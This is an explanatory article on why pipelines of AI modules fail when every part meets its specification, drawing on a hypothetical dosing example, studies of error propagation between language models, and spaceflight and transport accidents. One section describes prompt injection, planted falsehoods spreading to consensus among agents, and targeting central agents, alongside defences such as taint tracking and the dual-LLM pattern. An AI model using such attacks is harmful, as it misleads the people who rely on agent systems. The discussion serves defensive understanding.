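# Locating faults in AI systems built from several modules that each behave as designed

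## What a pipeline of AI modules is and how it can fail with no broken part

Many AI products consist of several programs that work in sequence. For example, one program might turn a photograph into text, a language model picks facts out of the text, another program checks the facts, and a user sees the result. Each of these parts is a module, with its own input, output and task. Modules form a pipeline when the output of one is the input of another. Modules nearer the original input are upstream, and those nearer the final result are downstream.

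Engineers also use the term "compound AI systems". *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic, 2026) defines these as AI models and ordinary software joined by explicit control logic. That logic determines which component handles an input, what context it receives and how the system combines the results. A module can contain no AI at all, as with a fixed algorithm, a database or a code interpreter. Some modules exist only to check others. A verifier tests an output and triggers another attempt if the quality is too low, while a guardrail filters inputs and outputs. *SETA* (2026), which presents a statistical method for attributing faults, models each module as a function that computes an output, together with a routing rule that determines where the output goes next. In this model, the connections between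 modules are also parts of the system, and a fault can lie in them.

Chains of language-model calls are now the dominant architecture for AI applications in production, according to *QUIVER* (2026), a framework for measuring how small changes spread through such chains. *QUIVER* also states that when a pipeline returns a poor answer, the people running it cannot tell which module is responsible.

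### A prescription reader on a phone

*Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (Jayaraman, 2026) analyzes one small pipeline. A user photographs a prescription. A text-recognition engine turns the photograph into text and attaches a confidence score, and a gate rejects the photograph if the score is below 0.87. A small language model then extracts a list of medicines with their doses, frequencies and durations. Next, a "backstop" of fixed rules deletes any medicine that the text does not support. The remaining medicines appear on a card, which the user can turn into a reminder or dismiss.

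One of the backstop's rules guards against invented numbers by replacing the model's frequency and duration with values found within 50 characters of the drug's name. In one test, a larger language model correctly gave atorvastatin as one dose a day. The 50-character window reached into the neighbouring line, where metformin was marked "BD" (twice a day), so the rule changed atorvastatin to two doses a day. Across three variants of the pipeline, this rule introduced seven of the eight dosing errors on correctly named drugs.

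The test used only 49 photographs of 15 made-up prescriptions in one person's handwriting, so the seven out of eight can't be generalized to other prescription readers. But a single instance is enough to show that a pipeline can fail with no broken part. The model had the right answer and the rule after it did what its author wrote it to do, yet the card came out wrong. The error came from a false assumption, which Jayaraman lists among the backstop's premises, that each medicine sits on one line with its details close to its name.

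### Specifications and contracts

We can call a part broken only if we know what it was supposed to do. For an engineered part, we would normally look for that in its specification, which states what the module must do, for which inputs, and how often it may be wrong. A contract is a specification that states what the module may assume about its input and what it guarantees about its output if those assumptions hold.

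The idea comes from commerce. *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) gives the example of a courier in Paris. The client hands over a package of no more than 5 kg and pays 100 francs, and the courier delivers it within four hours. If the package weighs 8 kg, the courier owes the client nothing. In software, the client's obligation is the precondition, which must hold before one routine calls another, and the supplier's obligation is the postcondition, which must hold afterwards. A broken precondition is a bug in the caller, and a broken postcondition is a bug in the routine it called. A routine that states no precondition has to handle any input. Engineers can also write these contracts as logical formulas and have a machine check them, but informal contracts already divide the obligations between the caller and the routine.

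### The dosing example

A hypothetical hospital pipeline has three modules. The form reader, a trained model, extracts a patient's weight from a scanned form. The calculator, a line or two of ordinary code, prescribes 2 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight. The checker rejects any dose above 400 mg.

| Module | What it may assume | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Form reader | A scanned form with a number in the weight field | That number, without a unit, correct on at least 99% of forms |
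| Calculator | The patient's weight in kilograms | A dose in milligrams equal to twice that number |
| Checker | A dose in milligrams | Rejection of any dose above 400 mg and release of every other |

The patient weighs 70 kg, or 154 lb, so the right dose is 140 mg. Things can go wrong in at least three ways.

- **Case 1, a gap between specifications.** The form gives the weight as 154 lb. The form reader returns "154", without a unit, as its specification requires. The calculator prescribes 308 mg.
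- **Case 2, a tolerated error.** The form gives the weight as 70 kg. The form reader returns 170, one of the 1% of misreadings that its specification allows. The dose is 340 mg.
- **Case 3, a broken form reader.** A bug makes the form reader return the previous patient's weight, 150 kg. The dose is 300 mg.

The checker releases the patient's dose every time, even though it is more than twice the right dose. Its limit of 400 mg is the dose for a 200 kg patient. Reading pounds as kilograms multiplies a dose by about 2.2, so the checker catches that mistake only in patients who weigh more than 200 lb (about 91 kg).

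The example is invented, but hospitals make these mistakes without AI too. *Update on Medication Errors Associated with Incorrect Patient Weights* (Bailey, Gaunt and Grissinger, 2016) analysed 1,291 reports from Pennsylvania and found confusion between pounds and kilograms in 300 of them. In one, a physician entered 160 lb as 160 kg. The pharmacy mixed alteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, for a patient of that weight, and the nurses verified the dose against the same wrong figure. The patient bled and needed intubation. Harm that serious was rare (11 of the 1,291 events), but about three-quarters of the errors reached a patient. The paper also mentions transposed digits and the use of another patient's weight, which closely resemble cases 2 and 3. Forms in pounds are not unusual either. The US Emergency Nurses Association (ENA, 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which fewer than 60% of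 hospitals recorded adults' weights in kilograms only.

### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineering, the study of how far people can justifiably rely on computing systems, distinguishes between "fault", "error" and "failure", which everyday speech uses more or less interchangeably. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers to its user, who may be a person or another module, departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so identifying one requires someone's judgment. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it, and many errors never reach an output.

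Case 3 illustrates the whole chain. Suppose the form reader's code lacks a line to clear the stored weight before each new form. This omission is a fault, but it stays dormant as long as each new weight overwrites the old one. When the program cannot parse a weight field, 150 stays in memory where 70 should be, which is an error. The form reader fails when it passes 150 to the calculator. For the calculator, that failure is an external fault, a cause from outside that puts a wrong value inside it. The calculator then uses the wrong weight to compute a wrong dose and passes that on. Each module's failure becomes the next module's fault in this way until the drug reaches the patient.

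Avižienis and colleagues hold that an external fault can cause an error only where the receiving system already has a vulnerability, which they class as an internal fault. Taken strictly, this gives the calculator a fault of its own, because it accepts 150 without checking it. Meyer argues instead that if a contract leaves a condition to the caller, the routine should not test it again, since redundant checks add complexity and complexity leads to bugs. Meyer's view suits this calculator better. People do weigh 150 kg, and nothing in the number shows that it belongs to somebody else, so no check on the calculator's input alone could have caught the mistake without also rejecting patients who really weigh that much. The vulnerability belongs to the pipeline as a whole, which relies on a single reading of the weight and has nothing to compare it with. Avižienis and colleagues call this kind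 of accepted dependence trust. They measure it by how little a system does to tolerate another's failures, and add that the acceptance may be unthinking.

Case 1 is different because no module contains a defect that testing it alone would reveal. The form reader returned exactly the number on the form. Avižienis and colleagues allow for this by defining failure relative to a system's function, which is what people intend it to do, so a service can satisfy its written specification and still fail. The cause is then a specification fault, which could be in either module's specification, since the form reader's could have required a unit in the output and the calculator's could have required one in the input. By Meyer's rule, a broken precondition is the caller's bug, and the caller here is the code that passes the number from one module to the other. The person who wrote that code was the one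 in a position to compare the two contracts.

*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) opens with a similar mismatch. A search module finds documents, and a language model writes answers from them. A rebuild of the search index changed the scaling of the numerical vectors that represent the documents, and 40% of the top results became irrelevant. Answer quality fell from 0.82 to 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but every module passed its health checks and nobody noticed the problem for eleven days. Paul and Nandy conclude that no single component was broken, but whether a component counts as broken can depend on its specification. If the index's specification had fixed the scaling, the rebuilt index would have been the broken part. Similarly, in the dosing example, if the form reader's guarantee had included "in kilograms", the same output "154" would have been a malfunction.

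In case 2, the form reader fails because 170 is the wrong number, but it still meets its specification. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish a single service failure from a dependability failure, which occurs when service failures are more frequent or more severe than the specification accepts. Establishing a dependability failure requires counting errors across many forms. A hospital that scans 1,000 forms a day can get ten wrong weights a day from a form reader that meets its specification. The specification in the example also sets no limit on severity, so reading 70 as 71 counts the same as reading 70 as 170. Whoever accepted the 1% error rate may not have considered this.

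### Three questions in one

People who ask "where is the fault?" after such an overdose may be asking any of three questions, which have different answers: which module departed from its specification, which change would have prevented the harm, or who should be held responsible.

| Case | Weight passed on | Dose | Module that departed from its specification | One change that would have prevented the overdose |
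|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 154 | 308 mg | None | A form that accepts kilograms only |
| 2 | 170 | 340 mg | None | A second, independent reading of the form |
| 3 | 150 | 300 mg | Form reader | A fix for the bug |

Only case 3 has a plainly broken part. The calculator met its contract in every case, since it only had to double the number it received. The checker also met its contract, though its limit was a poor safeguard because it let all three doses through. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) warn against equating "it works" with "it meets the vendor's claims", because the vendor may have chosen specifications that do not solve the problem. They find the alternatives just as difficult, because "fit for its intended use" is hard to apply when that use is impossible, and "meets stakeholders' expectations" is broad enough to cover nearly every ethical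 complaint about AI. Philosophers also disagree about what determines a part's function.

Each case could have been prevented in several ways, few of which involve repairing a broken module. NCC MERP, a US council that works to prevent medication errors, recommends that screens and forms prompt for weight only in metric units, which would have prevented case 1 but not the other two. It also recommends, for patients under 18, an alert when the entered weight is far from the expected one. An adult version that compared each weight with the patient's last recorded weight would probably have prevented all three cases. So would a limit of 250 mg in the checker, though it would also reject the right dose for everyone over 125 kg. A calculator that refused numbers without a unit would have prevented case 1, but that doesn't mean the existing calculator malfunctioned. Similarly, the number rule in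 the phone prescription reader had been running exactly as written, but dosing errors fell from 12 to 3 when Jayaraman restricted it to each drug's own line in a later version of the pipeline.

Who should answer for the harm depends on what the people and organisations involved promised, what they could have foreseen and what the law requires of them. The natural candidate is whoever connected the modules in case 1, whoever accepted a 1% error rate for a number that sets a dose in case 2, and the supplier of the form reader in case 3. Real contracts can leave responsibility unsettled even when there is only one supplier. In Utah, the company Doctronic has been running an AI system for renewing prescriptions since January 2026. TechTarget's article *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the health-policy scholar Michelle Mello found the contract unclear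 about the company's accountability if prescribing errors injure patients.

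## How a wrong output passes through modules that work

In all three dosing cases, the calculator and the checker received a wrong number, did what their contracts required and let the overdose through. Passing an error on is only one of several things a working module can do with a wrong input.

The calculator *passes on* the error, so a weight that is 2.2 times too high gives a dose that is 2.2 times too high. Other modules *mask* errors by producing the same output for the right and the wrong input. If the drug came only in 50 mg tablets, a 70 kg patient would get three tablets even if the form reader returned 71. Thresholds can *amplify* an error, since a one-kilogram mistake may push a patient over the limit for a different treatment. To *repair* an error, a module needs information beyond the wrong input, such as the patient's last recorded weight. A module can also *spoil* a right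 input, as the rule in the phone prescription reader did when it turned a correct one dose a day into two. An error that starts in a module is an introduced error, and one that the module received and passed on is an inherited error.

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models correct or pass on false claims from earlier models. They ran 500 chains of two or three models that wrote about topics such as DNA and the Roman Empire. Each model saw the original question and every earlier answer. They split the answers into single factual claims and followed each one from model to model. The next model corrected a false claim in 35% of the transitions they classified, weakened one in 19%, left one unchanged in 21% and made one worse in 7%. It deleted a claim in another 11%, and distorted or needlessly removed a correct one in 4%.

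In the chains of three, the average hallucination score fell from 0.42 to 0.27 (lower is better), but factual accuracy also fell, from 78.9% to 76.9%. Deletion helps explain both changes, because removing a false claim improves the score without supplying the true one, and some true claims are deleted too.

### What the interface leaves out

A downstream module can use only what the interface carries, which is usually less than the upstream module had. In case 1, the unit was missing. Confidence is often missing too. A form reader may score 170 only slightly higher than 70, but once it outputs "170", the number looks the same as one read from perfect print. The output also drops the 70, so a later module can't compare both candidates with the patient's last weight. The number's origin is lost as well. If one system copies the weight from the form and another copies it from the first system,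 a third may find two matching weights and treat them as independent readings.

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested a chain of four language models in which each model after the first received only the previous one's text. The first extracted figures from company filings, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third wrote a report, and the fourth reviewed the report without seeing the filings. They planted 346 wrong numbers in the first model's output. In their example, a cost of $63.1 billion appears as $71.2 billion. The second model calculates an 8.3% increase from the wrong figure, the third writes a sentence about supply-chain disruptions, and the fourth approves the report.

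GPT-4o, auditing without the right answers, flagged 72% of the planted errors in the first model's output but only 51% in the final report. Even for a program that compared the text with reference figures, the rate fell from 92% to 67%. Singh and Pawar attribute this to each step transforming the error, so that the original claim no longer exists in a form that anyone can look up. But some of the errors may have disappeared before the final report, leaving nothing for a checker to find. When the researchers ran the chain on another model without any checks, only 61% of the planted errors survived to the final report.

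Singh and Pawar also tried checks at different points. With a check after every handoff, 16% of the errors survived, compared with 58% with a single check at the end. They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than its presence. In their set-up, however, the final check could only flag errors, because no later module remained to correct them, so the comparison doesn't isolate timing. All the checks also relied on reference figures that a real pipeline would rarely have. The first check alone caught 75% of the errors, so a safer conclusion is that checks work best while a number can still be compared with its source. Catching an error did not always repair it. In 87 of 266 catches, the next model dropped the wrong figure without putting in the right one.

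### Why plausible errors travel further

A check that uses only a value can reject only values that would be unusual if everything upstream were right. Almost any check would stop an adult's weight of 1,540 kg, but an incorrect weight of 154 kg could pass because some adults do weigh that much. The errors that reach the end of the pipeline are therefore the plausible ones.

Singh and Pawar asked four language models to find the wrong numbers planted in the finance chain, using the first module's output, where the errors were easiest to spot. Depending on the model, they caught 71–98% of the wrong percentages but only 49–86% of the wrong dollar amounts. A percentage that is several points off often looks odd, but a cost figure that is 15% too high can easily look plausible for a large company.

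An incomplete message can also be plausible, since it may read like a complete one. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disrupted messages between language-model agents in a study of more than 29,000 runs. Among failures with complete detection records, 21% gave no immediate sign of trouble, but the share rose to 76% when the fault had removed part of a message's content.

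A false record can do even more damage if it leads the next module to do nothing. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) examines an agent that makes bookings while a separate module tracks which tasks are done. The researchers corrupted that module's records at random, at two rates. At each rate, all six runs whose only corruption was a false "done" mark failed, while none of the eight whose only corruption was a lost link did. When a task was falsely marked done, the agent skipped it, which would have been correct if the mark had been true.

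### The arithmetic of repair and harm

Suppose that a share x of the results entering a stage is wrong. The stage repairs a wrong result with probability r and spoils a right one with probability h. The wrong results that leave the stage are the ones it failed to repair plus the ones it spoiled:

next x = x(1 − r) + (1 − x)h

If h = 0.02, r = 0.1 and 2% of the results are wrong at the start, the next stage leaves 0.02 × 0.9 = 1.8% unrepaired and spoils 0.98 × 0.02 = 1.96%, so about 3.8% are then wrong. If every later stage has the same rates, the share of wrong results keeps rising, but by less each time.

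| Further stages | Share of wrong results |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% |
| 1 | 3.8% |
| 2 | 5.3% |
| 5 | 8.9% |
| 10 | 12.6% |
| 20 | 15.5% |

The share of wrong results settles where repairs and new errors balance, which is when xr = (1 − x)h, or x = h/(h + r). Here that is 0.02/0.12, or about 17%. This level does not depend on the starting share. In a pipeline with the same rates that starts with 40% of its results wrong, the share also falls toward 17%. With no repair, it approaches 100%.

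An extra stage helps only if it repairs more results than it spoils. When nearly all results are already correct, it can spoil far more than it can repair. If 2% of results are wrong and the stage spoils 2% of the correct ones (h = 0.02), it would have to repair 98% of the errors to break even.

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives this break-even condition and shows how much the two rates depend on what a model receives. In one experiment, the language models Llama 3.2 and Mistral solved 500 arithmetic problems, and each then tried again with the other's solution in view. Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and lost only 10 of its 173 right ones, so its accuracy rose from 35% to 85%. When Llama revised 357 programs that already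 passed their tests, it broke 28 of them, but it broke 100 when it could also see a contribution from Mistral.

Revision still helps more often than not. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reports that asking models to revise their own answers improved the pooled results on every benchmark tested. Gemini Pro, a strong model, gained less than weaker models on two of the hard benchmarks, as expected if it had fewer errors to fix.

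The limit h/(h + r) holds only if both rates stay constant. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same limit and tested it by asking eight models to reconsider their answers over five rounds. Predictions from a single round closely matched the measured accuracy. The test conditions favoured constant rates, because the same model received the same kind of request in every round. Reitich tested a chain of different models and found that accuracy predictions based on rates pooled over all tasks were about 12 percentage points too high for one type of problem. Using separate rates for each type reduced that error to about 2 points.

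The repair rate may also fall along the chain, because earlier modules have already fixed the easy errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes a similar pattern across models, in which stronger models make fewer shallow errors and the deeper ones that remain are harder to correct.

### What correlated errors do to the formula

Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, analyse a similar formula and warn that their results may not hold when agents share a model. If two modules have the same blind spots, the second is least likely to repair the errors that the first tends to make. If this cuts r from 0.1 to 0.05 in the example above while h stays at 0.02, the wrong share settles near 29% instead of 17%.

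But correlation can also lower h, because the cases that a later stage would have made wrong may already be wrong. In the extreme case, identical modules all fail on the same 2% of cases, so the share of wrong outputs stays at 2% however long the pipeline is, and extra checks don't reduce it.

Using models from different companies does not stop modules from sharing errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The typical correlation between human forecasters is 0.1–0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. More accurate models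 may make this worse, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more alike.

Errors can also cluster across cases. If a clinic switches to forms that record weight in pounds, every dose is wrong from that day on, so an average error rate is a poor estimate of the error rate on the worst day.

### A planner, an executor and a critic

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, measured repair and harm in a pipeline with three roles. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor solved the question with the planner's answer in view, and a critic reviewed both answers and gave the final one. A repair was a wrong answer that the next stage corrected, and a harm was a right answer that the next stage changed to a wrong one. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro filled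 the roles in eight combinations. The 673 questions covered code, logic and standardized exams.

| Model | Role | Repair rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Executor | 1.27% | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Critic | 2.66% | 0.25% |
| Claude Sonnet | Executor | 10.01% | 0.25% |
| Claude Sonnet | Critic | 3.04% | 1.90% |
| GPT-4o | Executor | 2.28% | 1.33% |
| GPT-4o | Critic | 5.20% | 0.89% |

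Repairs outnumbered harms in every row. The percentages match counts over all the exam questions, whether the incoming answer was right or wrong, so they are not the formula's r and h. For example, Claude's 10.01% as executor corresponds to 79 repairs in 789 answers. Judging by the planners' error rates, only about 160 of the incoming answers were wrong, so Claude repaired roughly half of the wrong ones and spoiled about 0.3% of the right ones.

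The critics reduced the share of wrong outputs only from about 11% after the Claude step to 9%. If they had done as well as the Claude step, they would have nearly halved the errors again. The critic was a different model in two of the three combinations, which may partly explain the small drop, but the result also fits with the remaining errors being the hard ones.

On the exam questions, 7% of plans were wrong when Gemini was the planner and 40% when GPT-4o was. Barrak also compared simple chains with chains that recorded answers and passed them on in a fixed structure. The structured chains were more accurate in 17 of 24 comparisons, and in one, accuracy rose from 61% to 98%. The best pipeline still barely beat Gemini working alone on the exam questions (93.5% against 92.4%). The measurements also depended on an answer key, which a pipeline in use seldom has.

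### How far one error spreads

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) inserted factual errors into six kinds of multi-agent workflow. Accuracy fell by an average of 16–27 percentage points, depending on the underlying model, when the error was in the input that all the agents shared, and by about 2–4 points when only one agent received it.

The message faults that Zhou and colleagues studied look far more destructive, since 80% of the runs in which a fault took effect ended in failure. Some of those runs might have failed anyway, but the main difference is probably what the other agents could still see. Agents with the right fact can outvote an agent with a wrong one, but a lost message may have contained the only copy of the evidence.

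The comparison of workflows supports this explanation. With faults present, agents completed 53% of their tasks in a flat arrangement but only about 3% in sequential and hierarchical ones. Most of the flat arrangement's advantage came from cases where the evidence could reach the agent that needed it by another route. Switching to the flat arrangement made 19–27% of the failed runs succeed in matched comparisons, while switching to a different language model did so for less than 5%.

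Yu and colleagues also tested whether the behaviour of individual agents predicts the behaviour of the whole system. They measured how strongly each agent's output changed when its input changed, then combined these measurements along the connections between agents. The predicted ranking of the test conditions had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.47 for a direct estimate from the inserted error to the final answer. The predictions were less reliable for the size of the effect.

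### When someone corrupts a module on purpose

Attackers can also exploit the way a wrong output passes between modules. In a self-driving car, one module may detect objects in camera images, another may track them over time, and a planner may decide when to brake. Someone who alters a road sign can make the detector report the wrong sign, and the planner then responds as designed to that wrong report. But the tracker may mask the error, because it combines many images and a few misreadings may not change its estimate. An attack that makes the detector misread half the images could therefore affect the car every time or never. To find out which, researchers have to test the whole system, including the brakes and the car's motion.

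Agents that use language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a document, web page or tool result contains text that the model treats as an instruction. Hostile text can also plant false information. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) reports that a single planted falsehood can become a consensus among all the agents in a system. In most settings tested, undisguised falsehoods had almost no effect, while falsehoods disguised as part of the agents' normal work did far more damage. An attacker can deliberately make a falsehood plausible, whereas an accidental error is plausible only by chance.

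An attacker can also choose which agent to corrupt. The damage in *From Spark to Fire* depended strongly on how central that agent was, so the 2–4 points that Yu and colleagues measured for errors at a single agent are a poor guide to what a deliberate attack could do. Corrections worked less well once other messages had built on the falsehood, and detecting it did not reliably stop the spread unless the system also undid or isolated what had followed.

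### Labels that follow the data

One defence is to restore the information about where data came from that interfaces leave out. Information-flow control attaches labels to data and updates them as a system processes it. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) uses confidentiality labels to record who may see the data and integrity labels to record which sources influenced it. When a module combines several inputs, its output takes the labels of all of them.

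Suppose an assistant reads an invoice from an unknown sender and drafts a payment. The account number in the draft carries the label "untrusted", and a fixed rule can block the payment until a person approves it. This method, often called taint tracking, also helps after accidents. If every dose in the hospital pipeline were labeled with the form reader's version, staff who found the bug in case 3 could list all the doses that depended on that version.

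Labels are harder to apply to a language model, which reads everything in its context together. FIDES, the system presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), gives each response the labels of all the messages and tool descriptions that the model received. This is cautious, but it marks many outputs as untrusted even though the untrusted text did not influence them. Over a long task, every item can end up with every label, and then the labels no longer distinguish anything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion.

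Designers can limit the spread of a wrong output by separating the work. In the "dual-LLM" pattern, one model uses tools but never sees untrusted data, and another reads untrusted data but has no tools. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes a related system, CaMeL, which separates the data from the logic that decides what the agent does next. Designers can permit exceptions, such as labeling a particular untrusted document as trusted for one purpose, but each exception reopens a route for errors. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that principled rules for relaxing labels are still missing.

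Tracking can also miss an influence. Traditional methods follow data through a program's memory, but a language model can reword a text, base a decision on it without repeating any of it, or save it and use it in a later session. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) introduces NeuroTaint, which is designed to follow all three kinds of influence. In tests on 400 scenarios, it detected untrusted data flowing into sensitive actions substantially better than FIDES did.

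Even a complete set of labels records only where each value came from. In all three dosing cases, the weight came from the hospital's own form reader, so a rule blocking values from untrusted sources would not have prevented any of the overdoses.

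## Accidents in which components met their requirements

The best-documented examples of working parts that act on wrong signals come from spaceflight and transport, where official investigators can compare the requirements with the code and the recorded data. These accidents are less clear-cut than the dosing cases because some part or person usually also fell short of a requirement, and investigators need a step-by-step reconstruction to tell how much that mattered.

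### Mars Polar Lander, 1999

The Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and never made contact from the surface. A review board appointed by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission for NASA, concluded in the *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) that the engines had probably shut down too early.

The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. A magnetic sensor in each of the three legs signalled contact with the ground. The flight software read the sensors 100 times a second and treated two consecutive contact signals from one sensor as a landing. The board reconstructed the descent as follows:

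1. The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres. The movement could make a sensor signal contact for up to about 33 milliseconds, long enough for the software to store "touchdown" for that leg.
2. The false signal ended, but the software kept the stored value.
3. At 40 metres, the software tested for sensors that were stuck on. The sensor now correctly signalled no contact, so it passed.
4. The software had a stored touchdown from a healthy sensor, so it shut down the engines. The lander fell the rest of the way and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second.

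The engineers had meant to prevent this with a system-level requirement that barred the software from using the sensor data above 12 metres, a limit they later changed to 40. But the requirement didn't mention false signals, and JPL found that the software's own specification omitted it while including the requirements around it. The programmers met the specification they had, and the tests had the same gap because engineers designed them to verify the stated requirements. A test of the unfolding legs in June 1998 might still have exposed the flaw, but a wiring error kept the sensor signals from reaching the software, and technicians didn't repeat the test after fixing the wires.

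The lander sent no data during its descent, so this explanation rests on later tests. The flaw was discovered when an engineer working on the next lander pressed a touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised to see the engines shut down. In each of two trials of that lander's legs, at least one leg gave a false signal that lasted long enough to cause a shutdown. The board had "little doubt" about the probable cause but could not rule out others.

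The software for the next lander contained one extra line, which cleared the stored value. The form reader in case 3 lacks a similar line, which is plainly a bug because the form reader is guaranteed to return the number on the current form. The lander's software specification contained no such guarantee, so the accident is closer to case 1, the gap between specifications. It differs from case 1 in that the lander's engineers had written down the missing condition but did not carry it over from one document to another. Nobody in the hospital had written down that the weight must be in kilograms when it leaves the form reader.

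### The Uber test vehicle in Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The perception software combined data from radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". The prediction software then used the classification and the object's past positions to generate likely paths. It normally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to an "other" object and treated it as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, the prediction software stopped using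 the object's earlier positions.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
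| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors had followed the woman for more than four seconds before the system registered an emergency. By then, avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber's limits allowed. The system suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had introduced because of concerns about false alarms. It then sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually, since its design did not permit maximum braking just to soften a collision. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

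Case 2 is the dosing case most like the Uber crash, because the error began with the kind of misreading that everyone expected occasionally. But the calculator in case 2 only passes the error on, while Uber's prediction software made it worse by discarding correct positions that would probably have shown the woman moving across the road. Even a correct classification might not have saved her, because the software did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing, although it could predict such a crossing from their speed if it continuously classified them as pedestrians.

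The car also had an operator in the driver's seat, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. She was looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, so if the operator counts as a component, one component did not do what Uber required. The NTSB also listed Uber's poor oversight of its operators as a contributing factor. It found that Uber had removed a layer of protection by switching off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them.

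Uber later simulated the crash with new software, which classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The new version kept an object's past positions when its classification changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere and no longer suppressed braking. Because Uber made these changes together, the simulation can't show how much each contributed.

### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

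Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board, according to ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people, after what HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* describes as a similar malfunction.

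Both aircraft had a control function called MCAS, which lowered the nose when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too high. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, describes how it worked. The aircraft had two flight control computers and an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but on each flight MCAS ran on one computer and used only the sensor on that computer's side. If the sensor's reading exceeded a threshold during manual flight with the wing flaps up, MCAS adjusted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse this with a switch. If the reading was still too high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The design was based on the assumption that pilots would fully undo each movement.

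The electronics rejected a sensor's value if they detected a fault in its circuits, but a sensor with sound circuits can still give the wrong angle. The Lion Air sensor was miscalibrated, according to Indonesian findings reported by The Phnom Penh Post. On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor gave 74.5° while the right one gave 15.3°. No airliner climbs at 74.5°, so a simple upper limit could have caught that value. Calibration errors can be much harder to recognise without a second sensor.

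These accidents most resemble case 3, since an upstream part was broken and the downstream function responded to its output as designed. But each aircraft carried a second sensor that MCAS did not use, while the hospital has no second reading of the weight. Boeing later changed the software so that MCAS would act only if both sensors agreed, and only once in response to a false value. The accidents also differ from case 3 because MCAS acted repeatedly on an aircraft that the pilots were also trying to control, whereas a dose calculation runs once.

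That loop gave people a chance to correct the error. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same false readings and landed safely after switching off the motor that moved the tail. The captain told the maintenance engineer about the disagreements in airspeed and altitude but not about switching off the motor, the detail that would have pointed most directly to MCAS.

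One part of the Lion Air aircraft did violate its requirements: the alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors. Boeing had specified this alert as standard on every 737 MAX, but the software Boeing received activated it only for airlines that also bought an optional display, about 20% of them. Lion Air had not bought the display, and KNKT found that the alert failed to appear when it should have. It is unclear how much this mattered, because the procedure for the alert gave pilots no action to take.

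### Leveson's accident model and STPA

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that a system made of reliable components can still be unsafe. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires. Safety depends on how the components interact, so engineers can assess it only for the whole system in its surroundings. Leveson cites the Mars lander as one example of an accident caused by interactions between components that had not failed.

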